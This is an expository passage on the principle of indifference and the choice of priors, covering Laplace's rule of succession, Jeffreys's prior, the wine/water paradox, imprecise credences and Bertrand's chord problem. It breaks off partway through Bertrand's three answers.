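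Laplace used the rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which calls the example "controversial and perhaps regretful", he put it at 1,826,214/1,826,215, which corresponds to about five thousand years of daily sunrises. The calculation treats the sun as a coin about which we know nothing except the past tosses, the assumption Price had warned about.

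After *n* successes in *n* trials, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* trials all succeed, which approaches zero as *m* grows. A person who is almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow should therefore give only an even chance to its rising every day for another five thousand years. The flat prior also gives the exact value θ = 1 a probability of zero, and no run of successes can raise it. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), which defends Bayesian reasoning as a kind of logic, describes assigning a probability of 0 or 1 as "not an act of reasoning but of faith". By that standard, adopting the flat prior out of ignorance is an act of faith, because it rules out every universal law in advance.

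The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this by reserving some prior probability for the law. If the law that every trial succeeds gets probability 1/2 and the other 1/2 is spread evenly over θ, then after *n* successes in *n* trials the probability of another success is Laplace's answer multiplied by (*n* + 3)/(*n* + 2), as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows. After ten successes, the probability that the next trial fails is 1/144, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's rule. Giving equal probability to the law and its negation also applies the principle of indifference, but to a different partition. Two observers who both apply the principle to the coin can therefore assign probabilities of failure on the eleventh toss that differ by a factor of twelve.

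### Sequences or numbers of heads

Bayes spread credence evenly over the number of heads, but one could also spread it evenly over the sequences of heads and tails. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared the two methods in *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955). His example was four balls drawn from an urn, each black or white, but it works equally well for four tosses of a coin. Carnap's method I gives each of the sixteen possible sequences a probability of 1/16. His method II gives each of the five possible numbers of heads a probability of 1/5, then divides that probability equally among the sequences with that number.

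Suppose the first three tosses land heads. Only two sequences remain, HHHH and HHHT.

- Under method I, each has a prior probability of 1/16, so the probability of heads on the fourth toss is 1/2. The same is true whatever the first three results were.
- Under method II, HHHH has a prior probability of 1/5. HHHT is one of four sequences with three heads, so it has 1/20. The probability of heads is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5, as the rule of succession also says.

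Carnap preferred method II because it allows us to learn from experience. He considered it unreasonable to ignore all observations, and pointed out that Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Keynes, in one chapter of his book, had nevertheless recommended method I. But he also admitted that infinitely many consistent methods allow learning. *On the Principle of Indifference* counts this against him, arguing that choosing a method because it allows learning is ad hoc and that too many other methods have the same merit.

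A better objection to method I is that giving every sequence the same probability amounts to being certain that the coin is fair, since independent tosses make all sequences equally likely only if the coin is fair. The two observers know that the coin is bent and that θ could be anything, so they can reject method I without appealing to the value of learning. This doesn't establish method II, since any prior that spreads some credence over different values of θ will also let them learn.

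Both methods give probabilities that depend on how finely we divide the results. Carnap showed this with four balls that are either blue or white. The probability that all four are white is 1/16 under method I and 1/5 under method II. If we distinguish dark blue from light blue, the probabilities fall to 1/81 and 1/15. Carnap's remedy was to allow only the division that uses all the properties we can distinguish or care to distinguish. Observers with different vocabularies would still disagree, as with the colour of Keynes's book.

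### Grue and the order of events

The same pair of results can be described in more than one way. *Gruesome predictions* (Sven Neth, 2026) considers two emeralds, each of which is green or blue. If we spread credence evenly over the number of green ones, the probability that the second is green if the first is green is 2/3. Neth then borrows a word from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and calls an emerald "grue" if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second, and "bleen" otherwise. If we instead spread credence evenly over the number of grue emeralds, two grue, two bleen, and one of each all have probability 1/3. Two grue emeralds are a green one followed by a blue one. After a green emerald, the probability of a second green one is then only 1/3. An observer who thinks in terms of grue and bleen would therefore expect a blue emerald after a green one, where we would expect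 another green one, even though she is just as indifferent as we are.

One reply is that the order of observations shouldn't matter, a condition called exchangeability. With three emeralds, Neth's "gruesome" prior violates it, because green-blue-blue gets 1/4 and blue-blue-green only 1/12. But one can also demand that the order of grue and bleen shouldn't matter, and the ordinary prior violates that condition. Neth suggests a reason to prefer the ordinary version that doesn't depend on language, which is that we are sampling at random and an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when we look at it. This reason relies on knowledge about emeralds and how we observe them. The observers of the coin can ignore grue only because they have the corresponding knowledge that θ stays fixed from toss to toss.

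Exchangeability also prevents an observer from learning patterns that depend on order. After a long run of emeralds that strictly alternates between green and blue, the ordinary prior still gives the next emerald a probability of about 1/2 of being green, whichever colour is next in the pattern.

Philosophers have asked whether indifference could justify induction in general. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer proposes using explanatory priority to decide which alternatives deserve equal credence. A coin's bias explains the sequence of tosses, not the other way round, so his proposal favours equal credence across biases. But the coin's shape and weight in turn explain its bias θ, and equal credence across shapes need not give equal credence across values of θ. Smithson examines Huemer's proposal and concludes that the principle of indifference, if anything,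 supports scepticism about induction.

White, who defended the principle against the partition problem, has also used it to argue that the world is more likely to be friendly to induction than unfriendly. According to *Fool Me Once* (2017), indifference makes induction no more accurate than random guessing in White's main test cases. This agrees with the No Free Lunch theorem in machine learning, by which every learning algorithm has the same expected accuracy if all possible states are equally probable. Neth relates the theorem to Carnap's method I, and argues in a talk, *Induction and Indifference* (2026), that even sophisticated versions of the principle do not vindicate inductive reasoning. The observers can learn about the coin because they know, before applying any rule of indifference, that the tosses share one fixed bias.

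### Jeffreys's general rule

Observers who accept that θ is fixed and unknown still need a prior over it. If they do not find Bayes's argument from the number of heads convincing, they face the same problem of parametrisation as with the square. In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whichever parametrisation they start from.

The rule uses Fisher information, named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, which measures how sharply an experiment can be expected to distinguish a value of the unknown from its near neighbours. For an experiment with result *x*, take the logarithm of the likelihood and find its slope as θ changes. The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope over the results that θ makes probable:

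I(θ) = E[(d log p(*x* | θ) / dθ)²]

For one toss, heads has probability θ, and the slope of log θ is 1/θ. Tails has probability 1 − θ, and the slope of log(1 − θ) is −1/(1 − θ). So

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1 / (θ(1 − θ))

The information from *n* tosses is *n* times as great. It is 4 per toss for a fair coin and about 101 per toss for a coin with a 1% chance of heads. A small change in θ is therefore much easier to detect near 0 or 1 than near 1/2. For example, it is easier to tell a 1% chance of heads from a 2% chance than a 50% chance from a 51% chance.

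Jeffreys's general rule sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For the coin this gives

p(θ) = 1 / (π√(θ(1 − θ)))

where π makes the total equal to 1. The curve is lowest at θ = 1/2 and rises steeply towards both ends. It gives a probability of 0.20 that θ is below 0.1, whereas the flat prior gives 0.10.

To see that the rule survives a change of parametrisation, suppose another observer uses φ, some function of θ. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to φ is its slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², so

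√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

This is the formula we saw for the side and area of a square, which converts a density from one description to another. An observer who applies Jeffreys's rule directly to φ gets the same prior as one who applies it to θ and converts the result. Two observers who describe the coin differently can therefore agree without conferring, as long as both use Jeffreys's rule.

But Jeffreys didn't always use it. Kass and Wasserman report that his earlier rules based the prior on the range of the unknown, with a flat density for a bounded interval, and that he noticed the general rule could conflict with them. When he tested hypotheses about the probability of an event, he used a flat prior over θ. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), a commentary on his main book, describes an older tradition of going to extreme lengths to justify a particular prior,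 "as if there existed one golden prior".

### The unlabelled jar

A third prior, proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), is named after Haldane, though it differs from the one he used for universal laws. It is improper, because the area under the curve is infinite at both ends. Jaynes argued for it with an imaginary population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and hold every sort of opinion about whether a trial will succeed. Everyone then receives the same evidence. Bayes's rule multiplies each person's odds on success by the same factor, which shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount. Jaynes called the population completely ignorant if the evidence leaves its distribution of opinions unchanged. Only an even spread over the log odds is unchanged by every such shift, and converting it back to θ gives 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

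The members of Jaynes's population disagree about how credible a success is, whereas the observers of the coin are uncertain about a physical property of it. At the end Jaynes has the population "coalesce again into a single mind", but he doesn't show that a distribution of opinions across people should also describe one person's credences about θ.

Jaynes supported the prior with an example from chemistry. We find a jar of an unlabelled compound and do not know whether it dissolves in water. When one small sample dissolves, we infer at once that the rest will too, yet Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve. With Jaynes's prior, the posterior is overwhelmingly concentrated at θ = 1. But Price had already suggested another explanation for this inference, which is that we already know a lot about the jar's contents, because we know that samples of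 one compound behave alike. If the same prior governed our beliefs about a bent coin, a single head would make us almost certain that it always landed heads.

If every toss so far has given the same result, the posterior is not strictly a probability distribution, because the area under its curve is still infinite, and the observer cannot state a probability for the next toss. Once she has seen at least one head and one tail, the posterior is proper, and her estimate of θ is the observed fraction of heads.

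Jaynes also showed that his prior becomes the flat one after one success and one failure. He concluded that the flat prior is right if we know that both results are physically possible, while his own describes a "pre-prior" state in which we don't know even that. On this view, anyone who can see both sides of the bent coin should start from the flat prior. But seeing a tail in two tosses tells us more than that tails is possible. A coin that lands tails once in a million tosses can land tails, but it very probably wouldn't in the first two. Learning only that both results are possible rules out θ = 0 and θ = 1, but doesn't change the prior's shape between them.

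### Three flat priors

Each of the three priors is flat in some parametrisation. The first is flat over θ, the third over the log odds, and Jeffreys's over the angle φ whose sine is √θ. This angle goes from 0 to 90 degrees as θ goes from 0 to 1. The Fisher information for φ is the same everywhere, so equal steps in φ are equally easy to detect.

Flatness alone is a poor reason to choose a prior, because any proper density becomes flat if each value of θ is relabelled with the prior probability that the true value lies below it. The observers therefore need a reason to favour one scale over another, and each prior has its own: equally likely numbers of heads, equally detectable steps, or opinions that new evidence doesn't disturb.

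After *s* heads in *n* tosses, the posterior mean of θ is (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*), where *a* is 1 for the flat prior, 1/2 for Jeffreys's and 0 for the third. This is also the probability of heads on the next toss.

| Prior density | Flat over | 3 heads in 3 | 0 heads in 10 | 30 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | θ | 0.800 | 0.083 | 0.304 |
| 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | angle with sine √θ | 0.875 | 0.045 | 0.302 |
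| 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | log odds | no proper posterior | no proper posterior | 0.300 |

### When data bring the priors together

After 30 heads in 100 tosses, the three estimates differ by at most 0.004, while the posterior standard deviation of θ is about 0.046. The estimates from the flat prior and Jeffreys's prior never differ by more than 1/(2*n*), so their disagreement shrinks faster than the posterior standard deviation. Savage relied on this convergence. It happens because the observers agree about the likelihood, there is only one unknown, and each prior leaves some credence near every possible value of θ.

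Small probabilities are a partial exception. If an event has never happened in *n* trials, the flat prior gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial, and Jeffreys's prior gives 1/(2*n* + 2). Both approach zero as *n* grows, but the first approaches twice the second. Two engineers using these priors to estimate the risk from a device that has never failed will still differ by a factor of nearly two after a million safe runs.

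An observer who gives equal credence to every sequence of tosses in effect gives zero credence to the coin being biased. Data can't change a credence of zero, so even after a thousand heads in a row she will still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss.

Data also cannot separate two hypotheses that give the data the same probability, because Bayes's rule multiplies both priors by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, discuss a slightly modified example from the philosopher Karl Popper. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where all are white. If we only ever look at swans in Raleigh, no number of white ones will change the relative probability of the two hypotheses. Popper called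 this result "shattering". It is less alarming for one investigator, who can travel to another city, than for two observers who started with opposite preferences and have only the evidence from Raleigh.

Convergence can also fail when the number of unknowns grows with the data. Suppose we have a thousand coins, each with its own bias θ, and we toss each coin once. A hundred land heads. An observer with independent flat priors estimates θ as 2/3 for each coin that landed heads and 1/3 for each that landed tails, so her estimate of the average bias is 0.367. With independent Jeffreys priors, the estimates are 3/4 and 1/4, and the average is 0.300. Both averages are far from the observed frequency of 0.1. With a million coins and the same proportion of heads, the two averages would stay the same, and each observer would be more confident of hers.

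The error comes from treating the biases as independent. An observer who does so is almost certain before any toss that a large collection of coins will have an average bias near 1/2. Ritov describes this as a general difficulty for Bayesians with thousands of unknowns, because a prior that looks harmless for each unknown can imply very strong beliefs about all of them together, and a set of values that is highly probable under one prior can have almost no probability under a slightly different one. Kass and Wasserman also warn against trusting any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

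### The plan of the experiment

Fisher information is an average over the results that an experiment might produce, so Jeffreys's prior depends on which experiment one has in mind. So far the plan has been to toss the coin a set number of times. Suppose instead that an observer plans to keep tossing until she has seen *r* heads. She will need *r*/θ tosses on average, and each carries information 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Multiplying the two gives

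I(θ) = *r* / (θ²(1 − θ))

The square root is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). This prior is improper, and it gives much more weight to small values of θ than the prior for a fixed number of tosses does, because she would toss a coin that rarely lands heads many times and so learn a great deal about θ.

Two observers watch the same coin. One plans to stop after ten tosses, the other after the third head. The third head comes on the tenth toss, so both stop then. The likelihood is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷ for both of them, but the first estimates θ as 3.5/11, or 0.318, and the second as 3/10.5, or 0.286. They knew the same things about the coin beforehand, accepted the same rule and saw the same tosses. Their estimates differ only because they had different plans for when to stop.

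Someone who finds the ten results in a notebook, with no record of the plan, cannot apply the rule. The flat prior and Jaynes's prior don't depend on the plan. Neither do most Bayesian calculations, since once the prior is fixed only the likelihood of the actual data matters.

A defender of Jeffreys's rule can say that the prior is meant as a neutral starting point for a particular experiment, not as a description of what the observer believes about the coin, and that what counts as neutral may reasonably depend on what the experiment can reveal. This is consistent with Jeffreys's later view of priors as conventions, but it gives up the claim that the prior follows from the observer's information, because the plan to stop at the third head is not evidence about the coin. The observers could restore agreement by always applying the rule to a single toss, whatever experiment they plan. But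 that would also be a convention, and nothing they know about the coin would lead each of them to adopt it independently.

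## Wine mixed with water

Observers of a bent coin can keep tossing it until their priors hardly matter. Now suppose that two people see a sealed glass of wine mixed with water and cannot taste or weigh it. They know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. How probable is it that the ratio is at most 2?

The problem comes from Richard von Mises, a mathematician who defined probabilities as frequencies in long series of events and saw no way to derive them from ignorance. In his 1928 version, the glass holds at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. Letting the ratio of wine to water range from 1/3 to 3 is more useful because the ratio of water to wine then has the same range, so we can test an answer by exchanging the liquids.

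### Four flat priors

The observers could spread their credence evenly over any of several quantities.

| Quantity with the flat prior | Its range | Part where wine/water is at most 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| wine/water | 1/3 to 3 | 1/3 to 2 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| water/wine | 1/3 to 3 | 1/2 to 3 | 15/16 = 0.938 |
| wine as a fraction of the whole | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 2/3 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| logarithm of wine/water | −1.10 to 1.10 | −1.10 to 0.69 | 0.815 |

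Every row describes the same event in the same glass. All four priors are proper because the range is bounded, so infinite totals do not cause the disagreement.

A flat prior over one quantity can imply a strong opinion about another. If wine/water has a flat density between 1/3 and 3, the height of that density is 3/8. By the change-of-variables rule, *u* = water/wine then has density 3/(8*u*²), which is 3.375 at *u* = 1/3 and about 0.042 at *u* = 3. An observer who is indifferent over wine/water therefore thinks a value of *u* near 1/3 is 81 times as probable as one near 3.

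The problem arises because the ratio of wine to water is the reciprocal of the ratio of water to wine, just as density is the reciprocal of specific volume in Ramsey's objection to Keynes. Norton adds the example of visible light. The wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres span equal intervals, but the corresponding frequencies span about 150 terahertz and 70 terahertz. Physicists use both scales, and neither is the obvious choice for someone who knows nothing about the light's source.

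### Exchanging the names

Suppose a translator swaps the words "wine" and "water" when copying the problem for the second observer. The second observer reads that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/3 and 3, which is equivalent to what the first observer read. If the observers know nothing else that distinguishes the liquids, the swap doesn't change their state of knowledge, so they should give "wine/water is at most 2" and "water/wine is at most 2" the same probability.

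A flat prior on wine/water fails this test because it gives the two statements probabilities of 5/8 and 15/16. A flat prior on water/wine also fails, with the two probabilities swapped. The observers have no reason to expect more of one liquid than of the other, but the probability that the glass holds more wine than water is 3/4 under the flat prior on wine/water and 1/4 under the flat prior on water/wine.

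The flat prior on the fraction of wine passes the test, since it is also flat on the fraction of water. So does the flat prior on the logarithm of the wine-to-water ratio, because exchanging the liquids only changes the logarithm's sign. This leaves at least two answers, 5/6 and 0.815.

Infinitely many priors treat wine and water alike. The ratio of wine to water is related to the fraction of wine as the odds on heads are related to a coin's bias, so the three priors for the coin all have counterparts here. The counterpart of Jeffreys's prior gives a probability of 0.825 that the ratio is at most 2. Any prior that treats the liquids alike must give "more wine than water" a probability of 1/2, or slightly less if it gives some probability to exactly equal amounts. The probability that the ratio is at most 2 must then be at least 1/2, but it can be as high as 1. A prior concentrated near equal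 amounts gives almost 1, and one concentrated near the two limits gives little more than 1/2.

The test also fails easily. An observer who knows that people usually add a little water to a lot of wine has a reason to distinguish the liquids. And with von Mises's original limits, exchanging the liquids rules out no priors, because water/wine lies between 1 and 2 while wine/water lies between 1/2 and 1. A flat prior on water/wine gives an even chance that water/wine is below 3/2, whereas a flat prior on wine/water gives an even chance that water/wine is below 4/3.

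### Mikkelson's solution

Jeffrey Mikkelson argued in 2004 that the problem has a correct answer, 5/6. On his view, a ratio is only a relation between two amounts of liquid, so we should apply the principle of indifference to the amounts themselves. If the total is fixed, an even spread over the amount of wine is also an even spread over the amount of water. One can picture the wine lying on top of the water before they mix, with the boundary equally likely to be at any permitted height.

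This explains why someone might prefer the fraction to either ratio. But the observers were told only about the ratio, and Mikkelson's answer needs further assumptions, including that the total is fixed, or at least that learning it would not change our credence about the fraction. Suppose instead that somebody poured the wine from one full litre bottle and the water from another, and that we spread credence evenly over the two amounts poured, each between zero and one litre. Given that the ratio lies between 1/3 and 3, the probability that it is at most 2 is then 7/8. We are still indifferent over amounts of liquid, as Mikkelson recommends, but we have limited the amount in each bottle instead of the total in the glass.

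The answer can also depend on whether we measure amounts by volume or by mass. The choice makes little difference for wine and water, which have nearly the same density. But if we replace the wine with a liquid three times as dense as water and keep the same limits on the ratio of volumes, a flat prior on the fraction by volume still gives 5/6, while a flat prior on the fraction by mass gives 25/28, or about 0.89. The problem gives no reason to prefer volume to mass.

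The prior that is flat in the logarithm avoids this difficulty. Switching from volume to mass multiplies the ratio by a constant, which only shifts its logarithm, so the answer stays at 0.815. Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, also favour a scale-invariant prior, one that keeps its form when we multiply the unknown by a constant. They connect it with Benford's law, the tendency of numbers in many tables to begin with low digits.

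But one still has to decide which quantity's logarithm to use. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen presents an objection by Peter Milne that uses ten cubic centimetres of mixture with at least one cubic centimetre of each liquid. A prior flat in the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water gives a probability of 0.5 that at least half the mixture is water. A prior flat in the logarithm of the fraction of water gives 0.267. This particular conflict can be settled, because exchanging the names of the liquids should not change the answer, and it does change the second one. The problem remains in general because converting a ratio to a fraction involves addition, and a prior flat in the logarithm keeps its form only under multiplication and powers. Observers who start from the ratio and from the fraction will therefore not arrive at the same prior by each taking a logarithm.

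*Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox* (Burock, 2005) adds several more solutions to Mikkelson's and concludes that a probability has no meaning apart from a sample space, the set of possibilities over which we define it. If so, two observers must share a sample space before it makes sense to ask whether they agree, and the wine and water problem does not specify one. As van Fraassen points out, the principle of indifference was supposed to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one. It cannot do that if the problem must already specify which quantity gets the flat prior.

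### The cube factory

Van Fraassen's best-known example is a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of at most 2 centimetres. How probable is it that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre?

- If the side has a flat prior between 0 and 2, the probability is 1/2.
- If the area of a face has a flat prior between 0 and 4, it is 1/4.
- If the volume has a flat prior between 0 and 8, it is 1/8.

A flat prior on the *n*th power of the side gives a probability of (1/2)^*n*, so we can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing *n*. Swapping the names does not help, because side, area and volume are not interchangeable the way wine and water are.

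A prior flat in the logarithm of the side, with density proportional to 1/*s*, would remove the conflict. This prior gave the same answer for the side and the area of the square, and it also does so for volume, because the logarithm of the volume is three times the logarithm of the side. For example, if we know that the side is between 1 and 3 centimetres, the probability that it is at most 2 centimetres is log 2 / log 3, or 0.631, whether we work with side, area or volume.

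The original factory, however, has no smallest cube. The prior is improper in that case because it gives equal weight to sides from 1 to 2 centimetres, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on without end. We therefore cannot use it to find the probability that a side is at most 1 centimetre.

We could impose a smallest side, but the probability that the side is at most 1 centimetre would depend on it. That probability is 0.77 if the smallest side is a millimetre and 0.93 if it is a thousandth of a millimetre, and it approaches 1 as the smallest side approaches zero. Two observers who both used a uniform prior on the logarithm of the side would disagree unless they assumed the same smallest side.

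Another reply keeps the flat prior but uses the observers' evidence to decide which quantity it should cover. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, calls this a popular response among those who think evidence leaves little or no room for choice about credences, and attributes it to Jon Williamson. On this view, someone who learns that the factory makes cubes of random side length should put a flat prior on side length and use geometry to derive the probabilities for area.

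Letting the wording determine the prior is sensible if the wording tells us something about the machines that make the cubes, for example that a worker sets the side length with a dial. Otherwise, a catalogue that lists face areas and one that lists side lengths would lead two customers to different priors for the same cube. Yet the customers seem to have the same knowledge, since each can translate one catalogue into the other.

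### A set of priors

Perhaps the observers were wrong to look for a single number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, representing a state of belief by one probability function is an unrealistic idealisation, and George Boole had similar doubts in 1854. The alternative is to represent it by a set of such functions, called an imprecise credence. A person whose set contains the four flat priors for the wine would say only that the probability of a ratio of at most 2 is between 5/8 and 15/16.

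A set of priors can stay the same even when every prior in it changes. Exchanging "wine" and "water" turns the flat prior on wine/water into the flat prior on water/wine and vice versa, so the set of these two priors stays the same. Bradley calls this weak invariance. Strong invariance requires every member of the set to stay the same, and he thinks it is appropriate only when we know that the things themselves are symmetrical. If we merely have no reason to distinguish them, he thinks weak invariance is enough. We cannot represent this difference with a single prior, because a set with one member is weakly invariant only if it is strongly invariant.

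Two observers could therefore share a set of priors even though one thinks in ratios and the other in fractions. If they want a set that stays the same under every possible rearrangement of the possibilities, their only option is the set of all priors, according to a theorem Bradley reports. That set includes priors that give probability 1 to the ratio being below 2 and priors that give probability 1 to it being above 2, so the probability that it is below 2 could be anything from 0 to 1.

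Observers with this set of priors agree, but they can never learn, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose a test strip is 100 times as likely to turn red if the ratio is at most 2 as it is otherwise. If the strip turns red, Bayes's rule multiplies each prior's odds that the ratio is at most 2 by 100. The odds in the set already ran from zero to infinity, and multiplying every number in that range by 100 gives the same range. The range would still be the same after a thousand red strips.

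Removing the unreasonable priors does not cure it. Bradley returns to the coin and considers only priors that do learn, whose credence in heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is

(γλ + *h*) / (λ + *n*)

where γ is the initial credence in heads and λ is how stubborn the prior is. A prior with λ = 1,000 responds to data as though it had already seen a thousand tosses. Laplace's rule of succession has γ = 1/2 and λ = 2. Every prior of this kind eventually approaches the true frequency, but some take much longer than others. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, a prior with λ = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.01 still gives heads a probability of about 0.011, while one with the same λ and γ = 0.99 gives about 0.99. If the set has no limit on λ, it always contains priors stubborn enough to keep the range from 0 to 1. Bradley credits Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, with the point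 that excluding initial credences close to 0 and 1 is not enough.

Bradley's remedy is to cap λ. The credence in heads starts anywhere between 0 and 1, but if λ now denotes the cap, then after *h* heads in *n* tosses the credence lies between *h*/(*n* + λ) and (*h* + λ)/(*n* + λ). Both bounds approach the true frequency as the tosses accumulate.

This also helps at the cube factory, once the observers have seen some cubes. Suppose seven of the first ten have sides of at most 1 centimetre. With a cap of 2, the probability that the next one does is between 7/12 and 9/12. The range is the same whether an observer sorts cubes into two classes by side or four classes by area, because only the number of cubes in the relevant class enters the calculation. A single prior that adds one imaginary cube to each class would give 8/12 with two classes and 8/14 with four.

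The observers must still agree on the cap to get the same range. With a cap of 100, the same ten cubes leave the probability between 0.06 and 0.97. Bradley thinks a person's cap reflects their attitude to epistemic risk, or how quickly they are willing to draw conclusions, and that requiring everybody to have the same one would go too far. So the observers no longer disagree over the choice between side and area, but they may still disagree because their attitudes to epistemic risk differ.

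Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that if belief inertia is possible, a person's state of belief may depend on whether she became aware of new possibilities before or after getting the evidence. Xu finds this hard to accept. Two observers could then have the same awareness and evidence but still disagree because they acquired them in a different order.

### White's coin

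Roger White, whose defence of the principle of indifference came up in the case of Sirius, has a more direct objection to imprecise credences. Suppose you have no idea whether some statement is true, and your credence in it is the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and paints over both sides so that you cannot tell which is heads. She writes whichever is true, "it is so" or "it is not so", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands showing "it is so".

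You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your credences in the two must be equal. Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2 and your credence in the statement was the range from 0 to 1, so at least one of them has to change. White finds it absurd that either should. The coin is fair, and the inscription would be on one side or the other in any case, so seeing it seems to give you no evidence about which side is heads or whether the statement is true.

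Bayes's rule determines which credence changes. The coin shows "it is so" if the statement is true and the coin lands heads, or if the statement is false and the coin lands tails. Under a single prior that gives the statement a probability of *x*, the probability of this is *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1/2. The posterior probability of heads is (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x*, and so is that of the statement. So the credence in the statement does not change, but the credence in heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This is called dilation. It would also have happened if the coin had shown "it is not so", so you knew before the toss that you would lose your precise credence in heads.

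Someone whose credence in the statement was exactly 1/2 avoids this problem, since both credences stay at 1/2. White takes this to favour precise credences and the principle of indifference.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defended imprecise credences in 2010, thinks the inscription is relevant. On seeing "it is so", someone who thinks the statement is probably true should think the coin probably landed heads, and someone who thinks it is probably false should think the coin probably landed tails. An observer whose set contains both opinions has learned that the coin's result is tied to something she knows nothing about, so her credence in heads becomes imprecise.

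This explains the dilation, but dilation can still make you miss a likely profit. Suppose your friend does the same with a hundred unrelated statements, and after each toss offers a bet that pays £3 if the coin landed heads and costs £2 if it landed tails. If you accept only bets that every prior in your set favours, you will decline all hundred. But before the first toss, you knew that accepting them all had about a 97% chance of making a profit. A defender of imprecise credences can avoid this by committing to a betting policy in advance or using a less cautious decision rule. Either way, the set of priors alone does not determine how to act, so two observers who share it may bet differently.

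### Does symmetry require imprecise credences?

Yoaav Isaacs, Alan Hájek and John Hawthorne argued in 2022 that symmetry itself forces people to use imprecise credences. If they are right, White's objection matters less. They imagine a particle that flies off in a random direction from the centre of a hollow sphere and hits one point on its surface. If we can rotate one region of the surface onto another, it seems that the particle should be equally likely to hit either.

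In 1947 Raphael Robinson proved that one can divide the surface of a sphere into four parts, A, B, C and D, with a strange property. One can rotate B so that it exactly covers B, C and D together, and one can rotate C so that it exactly covers A, B and C together. These parts are far too intricate to draw. If rotation never changes a probability, then

- P(B) = P(B) + P(C) + P(D), so C and D have probability zero, and
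- P(C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C), so A and B have probability zero.

But the particle must land somewhere, so the four probabilities have to add up to 1. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne conclude that some regions have no precise probability.

In *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (*Mind*, 2025), Goodsell and Nebel reply that the premises conflict even without numerical probabilities. They need only comparisons such as "equally likely" and a principle of additivity, by which adding the same separate region to two others never changes which is more likely. If B is as likely to be hit as B, C and D together, then adding A to both makes A and B together as likely as the whole sphere. Removing A and B from both then shows that C and D together are no more likely than an empty region. The same reasoning applied to C shows that C and D together are as likely as the whole sphere, so the whole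 sphere would be as likely as an empty region.

Keeping the symmetry therefore requires giving up additivity, which the account that Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne seem to favour does. But without additivity, precise numbers can satisfy the symmetry too. For example, one could give each region its outer measure, which is roughly the smallest total area of simple patches that cover it. So the argument gives no reason to prefer imprecise credences to precise ones.

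Goodsell and Nebel find a better argument in a weaker principle, which they call invariance. It requires only that rotating two regions together never changes which of them is more likely. Invariance is compatible with additivity, but given some other plausible assumptions it implies that some pairs of regions are not comparable in likelihood. They still reject invariance because it conflicts with ordinary judgments about what is likely. Suppose we divide the sphere into a thousand equal segments and paint all but one red. The particle is likely to land on red, any region at least as likely as the red one is also likely, and a region and its complement cannot both be likely. These judgments lead to a contradiction when combined with invariance and a few further principles. Goodsell and Nebel conclude that we should be suspicious of symmetry principles for regions like Robinson's.

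The result about the sphere does not settle the case of the wine. Every interval of ratios has an ordinary length, and several precise priors stay the same when wine and water are swapped, without any paradox. A set of priors is used here because too many precise priors satisfy the symmetry, whereas on the sphere none does. Observers could adopt the whole set or pick one prior from it, and the symmetry does not determine which they should do.

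## A chord drawn at random in a circle

The wine and water problem has one symmetry, the exchange of the two liquids, and infinitely many priors satisfy it. A circle has much more symmetry. It looks the same from every direction, and its geometry doesn't change if we enlarge or move it. A problem about a circle is therefore a good place to look for a case where symmetry leads two isolated observers to the same prior.

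The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed such a problem in his *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). If someone draws a chord (a straight line between two points on a circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

### Three answers

Suppose the circle has radius 1. A chord at distance *d* from the centre has length 2√(1 − *d*²). Each side of the inscribed equilateral triangle has length √3 and lies at distance 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when *d* is below 1/2. Bertrand calculated the probability of this in three ways.

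- **Distance.** Choose a direction and slide a line in that direction across the circle. If every distance from the centre is equally likely, half of the range from 0 to 1 gives a long chord, and the probability is 1/2.
- **Endpoints.** Fix one end of the chord and put a corner of the triangle there. The chord can make any angle from 0 to 180 degrees with the tangent, and the two sides of the triangle that meet at that corner cut this range into three angles of 60 degrees. Only chords inside the middle one are long, so the probability is 1/3.
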